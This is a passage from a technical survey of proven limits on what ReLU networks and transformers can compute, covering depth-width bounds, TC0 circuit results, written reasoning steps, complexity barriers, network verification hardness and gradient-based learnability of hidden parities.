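Exactness is also essential to the best known lower bound for computing the maximum of d numbers. Safran (2026), in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks*, proved that a network of depth k needs a width of at least

0.1 × d^(1 + 1/(2^(k − 2) − 1))

for depths from 3 up to log2(log2(d)). The exponent is 2 at depth 3, 4/3 at depth 4 and 8/7 at depth 5, so the required width always grows faster than the number of inputs.

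For depth 3 (two hidden layers), Safran proved a better constant, giving a required width of about d²/8. With 65,536 inputs, two hidden layers need a width of about 537 million, and three need at least 264,000. The binary tree has 16 hidden layers and a width of 98,304.

Safran looks at where the flat pieces of the maximum function meet. Counting the pieces could not have given this result, because the maximum of d numbers has only d of them and is never steep. The maximum has a fold wherever two inputs tie for largest, which gives one fold for each of the d(d − 1)/2 pairs. If the first hidden layer is too narrow, then by a theorem from graph theory there is a group of inputs for which that layer produces none of these folds. Safran sets all the other inputs to very negative values, chosen so that no first-layer neuron switches on or off as the inputs in the group vary. The first layer is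 then linear and can be merged into the next, leaving a network with one fewer hidden layer that computes the maximum of the group. For a network with two hidden layers, a group of three gives a contradiction, because one hidden layer can't compute the maximum of three numbers.

Safran's theorem is compatible with the later proofs that two hidden layers can compute any maximum, because it only sets a lower bound on width. General constructions are far wider than that bound. With eight inputs, the bound is 5, while Zimmermann's network has a width of almost 500 million. The width actually needed could be close to d², or it could grow exponentially.

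Approximation is again much easier. Safran reports an earlier result, obtained with colleagues, that a network with two hidden layers of width about d² can make the average squared error as small as desired if its weights can grow.

### Computing in superposition

The bounds so far concern networks with a single output, but a layer in a large network computes many features at once. If only a few features are active at a time, superposition lets n neurons represent exponentially many features in n, because a high-dimensional space has room for that many nearly perpendicular directions. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) found a much lower limit on the number of features a network can compute.

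The basic argument counts possible tasks. Suppose an architecture takes in m features, and some setting of its weights must perform each possible reordering of them. There are m! reorderings, each needing a different setting, so the weights must hold at least log2(m!) bits, which grows as m log m. For a million features, that is 18.5 million bits. If each weight holds 2 bits, the network needs about 9 million weights, or one square matrix with about 3,000 rows.

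The same limit applies to computing m features that are each the "and" of two inputs, if the architecture must be able to compute them for any list of input pairs in any order. With a constant number of bits per weight, m features need on the order of m log m weights. If the network also has a constant number of square layers, it needs on the order of √(m log m) neurons, so n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. The bound holds for any activation function, even if the network is wrong on a fixed share of the inputs, as long as that share is below one half.

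Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to the limit. For any list of m pairs of inputs, their network computes every "and" exactly, using on the order of √m × log m neurons and a constant number of layers. In this network, most outputs have a random set of neurons that both of their inputs feed. These sets resemble the codes that Adler, Alistarh and Shavit later found in small trained networks. Further steps remove the interference between overlapping sets. Because no interference is left to accumulate, any number of these networks can be chained together. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) contrasts this nearly quadratic capacity with an approximate method by Hänni and colleagues, which can imitate circuits only up to a width of about n^1.5.

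The construction assumes that at most two input features are active at once. Allowing v active features increases the number of neurons by a factor of about v × 2^v × log m, which quickly becomes impractical as v grows. The lower bound also depends on the order of the outputs. If the outputs can be in any order and the network may make some mistakes, Adler and Shavit could prove only that the weights need on the order of m bits.

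A more important restriction is that the lower bound applies to an architecture that must handle a whole family of tasks. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) stress that a network built for one particular task can be much smaller. Hänni and colleagues designed a network that computes the "and" of every pair of d features, about d²/2 outputs, with a width that grows roughly as √d. This is far below Adler and Shavit's limit for that many outputs, but it doesn't contradict the limit, because the list of pairs is fixed in advance and the weights don't have to specify it. The √d estimate also applies only when d is very large. In a simpler version, where each input feature has its own neuron, the width grows only as the eighth power of log d, but for a million features that factor alone is about 25 billion.

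The newest results give exact constants for a narrower question. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) store m features as random directions in one vector, with k of them active, and ask how many dimensions the vector needs for a single layer to compute the "and" of every pair. If k grows more slowly than any power of m, the vector needs between 2k ln m and 16k ln m dimensions, depending on how the layer sets its thresholds and whether the goal is no errors in a typical case or almost none on average. The second goal is harder because a rare unlucky draw can produce many errors at once.

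For a million features with 20 active, Li and colleagues' more detailed formulas give a vector of roughly 3,200 to 5,400 numbers, enough to read about 500 billion pairs. This does not break the n²/log n limit, though it seems to by a wide margin, because Li and colleagues count only the length of the stored vector, and every pair needs its own readout neuron.

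## Limits on what transformers can compute

A feedforward network has a fixed number of inputs, but a transformer can apply the same weights to a text of any length. Theorems about transformers therefore usually assume a fixed number of layers and describe what can be computed as the number of tokens, n, grows. A longer text increases the parallel computation in each layer but not the number of layers, so the number of sequential steps stays the same.

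Researchers make this precise by comparing transformers with logic circuits, whose gates each compute one bit from other bits. These are different from the circuits of weights discussed earlier. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest route from input to output. AC0 is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with fixed depth and polynomial size, which means that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n. TC0 is the larger class that also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.

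Circuits can use majority gates to count. For example, a circuit can test whether at least three of ten bits are 1 by feeding a majority gate the ten bits and five more that are always 1. A majority of fifteen is eight, so the gate outputs 1 exactly when three or more of the ten bits are 1. AC0 circuits cannot count in general, and mathematicians proved in the 1980s that they cannot compute majority.

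### Turning a transformer into a circuit

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can solve only problems in TC0. Logarithmic precision means that each token's vector, and every other value the transformer computes, takes at most c × log2(n) bits, where n is the number of tokens and c is a constant. With 1,024 tokens and c = 2, the limit is 20 bits, which is enough to store a token's position but not the whole text.

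The proof replaces each part of a layer with a circuit of fixed depth:

1. An attention score depends on two vectors, or 40 bits in the example. There are 2^40 combinations of 40 bits, which equals n^4, so a circuit can list the score for every combination and still have polynomial size. This lookup table has depth 3.
2. Attention is a weighted average, so the layer divides each score by the total. Adding up n numbers is an elaborate form of counting, and majority gates can do it at a fixed depth.
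3. A second lookup table multiplies each token's vector by that token's share of the total.
4. Majority gates add up the n results.
5. A third lookup table applies the feedforward layer.

The circuit does this for all heads and tokens at the same time. If s is the depth needed to add n numbers, a transformer with L layers becomes a circuit of depth

3 + (9 + 2s)L

where the first 3 is for the table that produces the initial vectors. Since n doesn't appear, a longer text makes the circuit wider but not deeper.

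Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that a simple program can construct the circuit for any input length n. If no such program were required, TC0 would include some problems that no algorithm can solve, because the circuit for each length could have the right answers built in. The assumption of limited precision is just as important. Earlier proofs that transformers can carry out any computation assumed unlimited precision, which lets a single number hold an entire text.

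### Padding and precision

TC0 is an upper limit, and an ordinary transformer may fall well short of it. On an input of n tokens, each attention head compares about n² pairs, whereas a TC0 circuit may have n³ gates, or n^10. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a transformer can reach this limit if enough blank tokens are added after the input. With n^k blanks, the transformer has one for every way of choosing k positions in the input. To find out whether any three of 100 numbers add up to zero, for example, it can use a million blanks, one to check each choice of three.

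Fixed-depth transformers with polynomially many blank tokens added to their input can solve exactly the problems in TC0. The proof uses slightly idealized attention, in which a head attends only to the highest-scoring tokens and divides its attention equally if several tie. Ordinary attention can approximate this at any fixed length, but the approximation breaks down on longer texts.

It turns out that few of these modelling choices matter. In May 2026, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, compared padded transformers of constant depth with different widths, precisions and types of attention. If precision stays constant as n grows, the transformers can solve exactly the problems in AC0. If it grows at least as fast as log n, they can solve exactly those in TC0. The width and the type of attention make no difference, as long as each token has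 enough bits in total to tell n positions apart. (The weights may change with n, but a simple program must be able to produce them.)

Constant precision prevents counting because small values round to zero. If numbers have eight binary places, the smallest positive one is 1/256. A head that divides its attention equally among 1,000 tokens gives each a share of 0.001, which rounds to zero. A wider network has more numbers, but they are equally coarse. No transformer of fixed depth and constant precision can tell, at every length, whether most of the tokens in a list are "yes". This limit doesn't depend on a conjecture, because AC0 has been proven to exclude majority.

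### Composing permutations

The best-known candidate for a task that transformers with logarithmic precision can't do is tracking the result of a long list of rearrangements. Suppose five cards lie in the order A B C D E. Swapping the first two and then the second and third gives B C A D E, but making the same swaps in the opposite order gives C A B D E. Because the order of the swaps matters, counting how often each one occurs isn't enough. Counting would be enough to track a dial with 60 positions, since its final position depends only on the total amount it is turned.

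A transformer can still combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, as the binary tree does to find a maximum. But each doubling of the list adds another round, so a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't use this method on lists beyond a certain length.

The claim that a fixed-depth transformer can't compose long lists of permutations depends on the unproven conjecture that TC0 and NC1 are different classes. NC1 is the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to log n. In 1989 Barrington proved that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1, so if TC0 circuits could do it, the two classes would be the same. Most complexity theorists believe they are different. For permutations of four or fewer objects, TC0 circuits are known.

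The impossibility has been proved for constant precision. If every item on the list is either "do nothing" or "swap the first two", the final order shows whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which AC0 circuits can't compute.

Other impossibility claims need weaker conjectures. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2023 result implies that transformers can't solve every system of linear equations if TC0 is smaller than P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Whether TC0 is smaller than P was still open in August 2026 (Kolaitis and Sengupta, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, 2026). That November, Anthropic published a proof of a different lower bound that researchers had sought for decades (explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP*, 2026). It concerns the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute certain polynomials, so it doesn't settle what TC0 circuits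 can do with bits.

### A lower bound without a conjecture

Some limits on transformers follow from how little information attention can carry. Suppose a text contains an n-entry table of a function f, then a table of a function g, then a value x, and the task is to find f(g(x)). *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) treats this as a problem for three people, in which Faye knows f, Grace knows g and Xavier knows x. Faye and Grace can each send Xavier one message but can't talk to each other. Faye doesn't know which entry Xavier needs, so she has to send nearly all of the n × log2(n) bits in her table.

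In a single attention layer, Faye's tokens can influence the answer only through sums. With H heads, vectors of d numbers and p bits per number, these sums contain H(d + 1)p bits. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that the layer can't solve the task if this is less than n × log2(n), where n is the number of entries in the table. For example, 8 heads with d = 64 and 16-bit numbers can pass on 8,320 bits, which is too few for a table with 1,000 entries because that requires at least 9,966 bits.

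The argument is much harder to make for several layers, because Faye's tokens could in principle learn what Xavier needs and send only that. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) gave the first proof of a limit for any constant number of layers that doesn't rely on an unproven conjecture. The limit applies to decoder-only transformers, the kind used in nearly all large language models, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

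Their task is a chain of lookups with the tables in an inconvenient order. For two lookups, the text might list every teacher's room on every day, then every pupil's teacher, then one pupil's name, and finally a day. The question is which room that pupil's teacher is in on that day. The entry "Ann: Mr Lee" could look up Mr Lee's rooms in advance, but it can't see the day, which comes later, so it would have to carry his room for every day. This is easy with five days. Chen and colleagues allow so many possible values that a small transformer can't do it. In general, there are L functions and

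i1 = f1(i0), i2 = f2(w1, i1), …, iL = fL(w(L−1), i(L−1))

The text gives the functions in reverse order, from fL to f1, followed by the starting value i0 and the values w.

In the proof, each table belongs to a player, and each layer is one round of messages. A player can learn from tables earlier in the text but can't remember anything that later players ask. Layer by layer, Chen and colleagues find a large set of possible earlier tables that the later players can't tell apart. After L layers, the last player has received the same messages for many versions of fL, even though they don't all have the same correct answer.

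They conclude that a transformer with L layers fails whenever

H × d × p ≤ n^(1/2^(4L))

where d is now the size of each head. For any fixed L, the transformer's width therefore has to grow at least as fast as some fixed power of n. With one more layer, a constant number of heads, a precision of log n and a head size that grows only as a power of log n are enough. In the school example, the first of three layers can bring the pupil's name and the day together at the last token, the second can find the teacher and the third the room.

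The proof depends on tokens being unable to attend to later ones. If they could, on the order of log L layers would be enough for this task, and a comparable lower bound for transformers without this restriction would imply a breakthrough in circuit complexity. Most later work still uses communication arguments. For example, *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) adapts the bound to a function that very shallow quantum circuits can compute but small decoder-only transformers of constant depth can't.

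### Writing out the steps

All these limits apply to a single forward pass, in which the transformer reads the text once and produces one token. Language models usually produce many tokens and read each one back as part of the input, a process that Merrill and Sabharwal's 2023 theorem explicitly excludes. Each token adds another pass, so the number of consecutive steps can grow with the size of the problem.

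Writing out intermediate steps makes the card task easy. The model writes down the order of the cards after each rearrangement, so each pass only has to apply one rearrangement to the last order written. Chen and colleagues' task also becomes easy, because a one-layer transformer can do it in L written steps. This proves that reasoning steps can help, without relying on an unproven conjecture.

Kolaitis and Sengupta summarize how the number of steps affects what transformers with logarithmic precision can solve:

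| Written steps | Problems the transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| On the order of log n | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | All that take linear time, and none that need more than quadratic time |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly those in P |
| Unlimited | Everything a computer can solve |

In the proofs for longer chains, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records one step: the symbol written, the machine's new state and the direction it moved. To take the next step, the transformer adds up all the movements to find the current position on the tape. It then finds the last step at which the machine was there and reads the symbol written then.

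Blank tokens can't replace written steps, because their content is fixed in advance and the transformer still makes only one pass. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this on small transformers trained to compose permutations from a group of 60. Transformers that wrote out every intermediate result were always right on lists of up to 128 permutations. With blank tokens in place of the written steps, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%).

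Transformers trained to write down only some of the intermediate results did no better than guessing. The theorems don't explain this failure. Four-layer transformers trained without written steps could follow about 30 permutations in one pass, so combining two at a time should have been possible.

### A model with a fixed size and context length

These theorems reveal little about any particular model. A real model has a maximum context length, so it has a finite number of possible inputs, and a large enough depth-3 circuit can compute any function of them as a lookup table. Membership in TC0 describes how circuits grow with n, but n is bounded for a single model. Merrill and Sabharwal accept that their result doesn't rule out practical transformers solving hard problems when n is relatively small.

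The constants are also enormous. For a model with 4,096 16-bit numbers per token and a context of about a million tokens, one token's vector has 65,536 bits and log2(n) is about 20, so c is about 3,300. The lookup table for attention scores would have 2^131,072 rows. A circuit that handled the numbers one at a time would be far smaller, but the example shows that a circuit of "polynomial size" can still be too large to build.

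Chen and colleagues' bound is no more useful at this scale. For two layers and a million tokens, it requires only that H × d × p exceed 1.06, which is true of every transformer. It rules out a two-layer transformer with H × d × p equal to 1,000 only if the text has at least 10^768 tokens. The bound for one layer gives more realistic numbers, but large language models have dozens of layers.

Context length also limits the positive results. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of a real context window. A model that must fit all its written steps in that window can't keep adding steps as its problems get longer, so the equivalence with P doesn't strictly apply to it either.

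Without writing out intermediate steps, the small transformers that He and colleagues trained could follow about 8 permutations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight before they started to fail. This fits the idea that depth limits the number of consecutive steps. But an eight-layer transformer could follow 256 permutations if each layer combined neighbours in pairs, so the measured limits depend on training as well as architecture.

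He and colleagues also gave the permutation task, described in ordinary language, to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights. With reasoning, the largest model was right 62% of the time on lists of four permutations and 29% on lists of eight. Without reasoning, no model exceeded 3% at any length. He and colleagues present this as agreement with their theory, but the models did equally badly on two similar tasks that TC0 circuits can solve, and a theorem about very long lists can't explain failures on lists of four. The failures are more likely to come from what these models learned than from what their architecture can compute.

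## Why stronger limits are hard to prove

Counting the possible settings of the weights shows that a network of moderate size can't compute most yes-or-no functions, but it doesn't identify any of them. Researchers have made very little progress on proving that an explicitly described function is hard for deep networks that answer yes or no.

### Two neurons for a threshold gate

The majority gates of TC0 circuits are a kind of threshold gate, which outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. Suppose the inputs are 0 or 1 and the weights and threshold are whole numbers. If z is the weighted sum minus the threshold, the gate should output 1 when z is 0 or more and 0 when z is −1 or less. Two ReLU neurons do this:

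ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z)

| z | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(z + 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| ReLU(z) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The difference rises gradually between z = −1 and z = 0, but z is always a whole number and so never falls between them. This also works for gates with fractional or irrational weights, because some set of whole-number weights of reasonable length always gives the same gate.

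Krishnan and Mossel use this identity to show how hard the remaining problem is. Replacing each gate in a threshold circuit with two neurons gives a ReLU network with twice as many neurons as the circuit has gates and at most twice the depth. So if no polynomial-size ReLU network whose depth grows with the input, however slowly, can compute some function, then no TC0 circuit can compute it either. Proving such a limit for an explicit yes-or-no function would therefore give an explicit function outside TC0, which complexity theorists have failed to find for decades. This obstacle doesn't apply to the path-counting theorem, because its outputs are exact real numbers. Vardi and Shamir had found a related obstacle in 2020 to proving separations between constant depths beyond depth 4.

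### What is known about threshold circuits

The best known lower bound for threshold circuits of any fixed depth dates from 1997. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved that a circuit of depth d needs on the order of n^(1 + 1/c^d) wires to compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s among its n inputs is odd. Here c is about 2.41. Any circuit for parity needs at least n wires anyway, because parity depends on every input. The next table shows how much the bound adds to that for a million inputs, ignoring constant factors, and how much it would add if c were 1.1.

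| Depth | Wires if c = 2.41 | Wires if c = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 million | 32 billion |
| 5 | 1.2 million | 5.3 billion |
| 10 | 1.002 million | 206 million |
| 50 | 1.000 million | 1.12 million |

According to *TC0 wires* (2026), an entry in an online list of open problems, nobody had improved the constant by August 2026. An improvement would matter because Chen and Tell proved in 2019 that if certain NC1-complete functions need n^(1 + 1/c^d) wires for every c above 1 and all large enough d, then TC0 and NC1 are different classes. Even with c = 1.1, the bound at depth 50 is only slightly above n, so a theorem that looks very modest would settle one of the main questions in the field.

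Small bounds can have such large consequences because some problems, like composing permutations of five objects, break up into smaller copies of themselves. Suppose a TC0 circuit could compose m permutations with m³ wires. To compose n of them, we could divide the list into blocks of length m = n^0.1, compose each block, and repeat with the results. The first round has n/m blocks and uses n/m × m³ = n^1.2 wires. Later rounds use fewer, and ten rounds are enough. The resulting circuit is ten times as deep, but its depth is still fixed. Smaller blocks would bring the exponent closer to 1. So proving that the task needs n^1.01 wires at every fixed depth would show that no circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size can do it. Allender and Koucký used this kind of argument in 2010 for the problem of evaluating logical formulas.

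The bounds are larger at depth two. Kane and Williams found an explicit function that needs about n^2.5 wires, and Chen, Tal and Wang proved a bound of nearly n^2.5 gates. *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM◦THR and THR◦THR* (Nag, 2026) raised the wire bound to nearly n³, even for circuits that are correct on only slightly more than half of inputs. Its hard function is less explicit, because the known way to compute it takes exponential time and a device that solves NP problems instantly. No strong lower bounds are known at depth three.

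No one had separated TC0 from NC1 by August 2026, and the lower bounds AI systems proved that November don't separate them either. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, the previously mentioned bound on computing polynomials. OpenAI then proved that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations, which matches the best known algorithm. Both results bound the number of additions and multiplications, not the number of gates that compare a sum with a threshold.

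OpenAI's matrix paper also proves a bound that comes closer to ordinary circuits. The size of tensor networks that check whether a list contains a repeated entry must grow faster than the length of the list. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) adds a computer-checked translation from circuits of two-input gates to these tensor networks. Until then, nobody had proved that any problem in NP needs more than a linear number of such gates. But a TC0 circuit can find repeated entries by comparing all pairs at once, so this problem can't be used to show that TC0 is smaller than NC1.

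### The natural proofs barrier

In 1997 Razborov and Rudich explained why the usual methods stop short of TC0. They observed that most successful lower bounds for a class of circuits rely on some property of functions that meets these conditions:

- No function that small circuits of this class compute has the property.
- A noticeable share of all functions have it.
- A computer can check for it in time polynomial in the size of the function's truth table, the list of its outputs for all 2^n inputs.

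"Natural Proofs" calls a proof natural if it relies on an easily checked property that most functions have but that functions computed by the circuits being studied lack. For example, if we fix most of the inputs of an AC0 circuit at random, the function that remains is usually very simple, whereas a typical function stays complicated. This is how mathematicians proved that AC0 circuits can't compute parity.

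For TC0, a property of this kind would break a pseudorandom function, a cryptographic function that uses a secret key to produce outputs that look random to anyone without the key. Naor and Reingold constructed one that TC0 circuits can compute. Suppose its key has 10,000 bits, and an attacker can request outputs for any 20-bit inputs without knowing whether they come from the keyed function or from coin tosses. The attacker collects all 1,048,576 outputs and checks for the property. Random outputs have it with noticeable probability, but the keyed function's outputs never do, because a small TC0 circuit computes them. By repeating the test with fresh keys, the attacker can tell the two apart. So if the pseudorandom function is secure, no such property exists, and no natural proof can show that a function is outside TC0.

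The barrier therefore depends on a cryptographic assumption. Naor and Reingold's function is secure if certain problems in number theory, such as factoring large numbers, are hard enough. The attack takes time polynomial in 2^n, and n can be any small power of the key length k, so the assumption is that breaking the function takes at least 2^(k^ε) steps for some fixed ε above zero. A new attack on keys of today's lengths wouldn't contradict this unless it also scaled much better than known attacks as keys grow. An attack that requires a quantum computer wouldn't contradict it either, because the check for a natural property runs on an ordinary computer. If someone broke Naor and Reingold's function, the barrier would still hold as long as any other pseudorandom function in TC0 remained secure.

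A proof can avoid the barrier by using a property that is rare or very slow to check. Krishnan and Mossel suggest looking in number theory, as they did for their path-counting theorem. They propose finding a function that a shallow network can't approximate, but by their argument this would be at least as hard as proving a limit on threshold circuits.

Another method turns algorithms into lower bounds. One can find out whether a circuit with n inputs ever outputs 1 by trying all 2^n inputs. *Extend the nontrivial-SAT frontier past ACC0∘THR* (2026) points out that an only slightly faster algorithm for polynomial-size threshold circuits of depth three would yield a new lower bound. Nobody has found such an algorithm that works for all of these circuits.

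### Attention and the fallen hypothesis

Because limits are so hard to prove without assumptions, many researchers instead prove that a limit follows from a plausible hypothesis. This approach suffered a setback in October 2026, but some of its results survived, such as limits on how quickly attention can be computed.

An attention head computes about n² scores for n tokens, but faster algorithms exist if the vectors contain few numbers. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) gives an algorithm whose running time is nearly proportional to n for vectors of two or three numbers, and to n^1.33 for four or five. For vectors of 64 numbers, a common size for an attention head, the exponent is 1.94, and the stated running time omits factors that depend on the dimension.

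The argument that longer vectors require about n² steps uses the orthogonal vectors problem. Given two lists of n vectors of zeros and ones, the problem is to find whether a vector from one list and a vector from the other have no 1 in the same place. An attention head can solve this if we use the vectors of one list, multiplied by a large number β, as queries, and the vectors of the other list, with their signs reversed, as both keys and values. The head then gives the most weight to the keys that share the fewest 1s with the query. Taking the dot product of its output with the original query, and reversing the sign, gives a weighted average of the overlaps (the numbers of shared 1s). Huang and Chen show that this average is within (ln n)/β of the smallest overlap. For a million vectors and β = 40, the error is at most about 0.35, so rounding gives the smallest overlap exactly. A fast algorithm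 for attention would therefore also solve the orthogonal vectors problem quickly.

The orthogonal vectors hypothesis is that no algorithm solves the problem in n^(2 − ε) steps, for any ε above zero, once the vectors are somewhat longer than log n. Until October 2026, the main reason to believe it was the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH). SETH concerns formulas with N true-or-false variables in which every clause, such as "x1 or not x2 or x5", has at most k parts. The hypothesis was that as k grows, the time needed to find out whether all the clauses can be true at once approaches 2^N.

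To connect the two hypotheses, we divide the formula's N variables into two halves, each with n = 2^(N/2) possible assignments. For each assignment, we write a vector with one entry per clause, which is 0 if the assignment makes that clause true and 1 if it doesn't. Two assignments, one from each half, together satisfy the formula exactly when their vectors have no 1 in the same place. If we could find such a pair in n^1.9 steps, we could solve the formula in 2^(0.95N) steps, and SETH would be false.

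SETH is false. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, OpenAI found an algorithm that solves k-SAT in about 2^(N log log N / √log N) steps for any fixed k, and Anthropic published its own refutation soon after. But the construction only turns formulas into vectors, so a fast algorithm for formulas doesn't give one for vectors. In November 2026, Chukhin's *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* still described the orthogonal vectors hypothesis as open.

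Nobody has refuted the main time bounds for attention, but they have lost support to different degrees. According to Huang and Chen, the bounds by Duman Keles and colleagues and by Gupta and colleagues follow from the orthogonal vectors hypothesis, which could still be true, although the best reason to believe it is gone. Alman and Song assumed SETH itself, so their theorem as stated no longer rules anything out. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, recover many other results with slightly smaller exponents by assuming a weaker hypothesis from 1990. This doesn't help with the attention bounds, because that hypothesis is too weak to separate 2^N steps from 2^(0.95N).

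The version with longer vectors still has some support. The construction above works for clauses of any length, and Brunner and colleagues note that the new algorithms don't refute the corresponding hypothesis for formulas with unlimited clause length. An attention algorithm that took n^1.9 steps times a fixed power of the vector length would refute that hypothesis. Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, removed another argument for the long-vector version by refuting a hypothesis about finding patterns in networks of three-way links.

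Chukhin shows, without assuming any hypothesis, that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with any fixed depth need at least n^(2 − ε) gates to solve the problem when the vectors are as long as a suitable power of log n. This bound agrees with the hypothesis, but such circuits can't even compute a majority, so we can infer little from it about ordinary programs. Zhou (2026), in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*, derives the hardness of orthogonal vectors from a new hypothesis, which researchers have had much less time to try to refute than SETH.

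The refutation also shows how far such hypotheses are from practice. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's best algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store such a formula, so even though SETH is false, this algorithm does no better than exhaustive search on any formula anyone will ever solve.

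### Checking one given network

The limits so far apply to architectures. It can also be hard to establish what one network does when all its weights are known. For example, a small ReLU network can represent any formula of the kind just described. For each clause, one hidden neuron computes

u = ReLU(1 − number of true parts)

which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. A neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(1 − sum of all the u's), which is 1 if every clause is true and 0 otherwise. Finding out whether this network ever outputs anything but zero on inputs of 0 and 1 is the same as solving the formula. If P and NP are different, no polynomial-time algorithm can do this for every network.

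The problem is harder for transformers that accept texts of any length. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2026) proves that deciding whether two fixed-precision transformers are equivalent is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with an exponential amount of memory. Such problems have been proved to have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this result, unlike the previous one, needs no unproved assumption.

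Even a small transformer can be hard to analyse, because a text can be the complete record of a long computation, and a small transformer can check that record. Checking it is much easier than producing it, since each entry depends on only a few entries from the step before, which the transformer can look up using attention. To find out whether the transformer accepts any text at all, and so differs from one that rejects everything, one may have to work out whether the computation ever succeeds. A maximum context length makes the question finite but doesn't make it easy. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 texts of 1,000 tokens.

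These theorems are about the worst case, and their proofs construct difficult networks. Other networks can be much easier to check. A ReLU network is identifiable if the only networks with the same architecture that compute its function are permuted and rescaled copies of it. We can check whether another network with that architecture computes the same function as an identifiable one by putting both into canonical form and comparing their weights, which takes little longer than reading them. So whether checking is hard in practice depends on what trained networks are like, and nobody knows whether large trained networks are identifiable.

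### Whether internals can predict behaviour

A broader argument is that no one can reliably predict a network's behaviour by studying its weights and activations, even with unlimited knowledge of them. This argument relies on computational irreducibility, an idea from the study of complex systems. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without simulating every day in between, but ecologists can't do the same for a forest, because each change alters the conditions for the next. The only way to learn what will happen to the forest is to let the process run. If an advanced AI system and its surroundings are more like the forest, studying the system's internals won't provide a shortcut. Simple, coarse models might still make reliable predictions, but only about a few broad features.

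Critics reply that the same argument would apply to any computer program that takes inputs and produces outputs, because its effects also depend on its surroundings. Yet programmers regularly predict a program's behavior from its internals by reading the source code. Similarly, people routinely prove that particular programs will eventually stop, even though no algorithm can decide this for every program.

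The irreducibility argument also conflates predicting exactly what a system will do with proving that it will never do certain things. The sawtooth network from earlier, which applies a function f to its own output k times, illustrates the difference. For large k, its exact output depends on very fine details of the input. Yet we can prove without running the network that its output is always between 0 and 1, because f never produces a value outside that range.

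But the reply shows only that internals aren't always useless. People organize most programs so that others can follow them, with named variables and separate functions for separate jobs. A trained network may have no comparable structure, or one too large for anyone to read. The forest comparison is only an analogy. Nobody has proved that trained networks are irreducible, and whether they are may depend on the property.

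## What training finds among the functions a network could represent

How hard a trained network is to analyse depends partly on which weight settings training tends to reach. An architecture can represent a function if some setting of its weights computes that function. The function is learnable with a given training procedure and kind of data if training has a reasonable chance of finding such a setting. A function can be easy to represent but practically impossible to learn. The function a network has learned is the one its weights compute when training ends.

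### Parity over a hidden subset

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) randomly chose some of the d input positions and trained a network to compute the parity of the bits there (whether the number of 1s is odd). The training data were random bit strings labelled with the correct answers.

It is easy to build such a network by hand. If s is the number of 1s in the positions that count, three neurons are enough for three positions:

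ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2)

This gives 0, 1, 0, 1 for s = 0, 1, 2, 3, and each further position needs one more neuron. The trained network had 10d hidden neurons, more than enough for any choice of positions. But its accuracy fell as d grew, and with around 30 inputs it still did no better than guessing after a reasonable amount of training.

The gradient is almost the same whichever positions count, so it carries almost no information about them. With squared error, the correct answers affect a weight's gradient only through their correlation with another function, the effect of that weight on the output. There are 2^d possible parities, and any two of them agree on exactly half of the inputs, so they are uncorrelated. The squares of the correlations between the weight's effect and all the parities therefore have a fixed maximum total. Their average is at most 1/2^d of that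 total, which is about one billionth when d is 30.

This holds for every architecture, so making the network wider or deeper wouldn't help. The examples contain enough information to identify the positions. Each one gives a linear equation modulo 2, and an ordinary program can solve for the positions from a few dozen examples. However, the argument covers only positions chosen at random, so training might still learn some particular parity.

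### Far fewer pieces than the maximum

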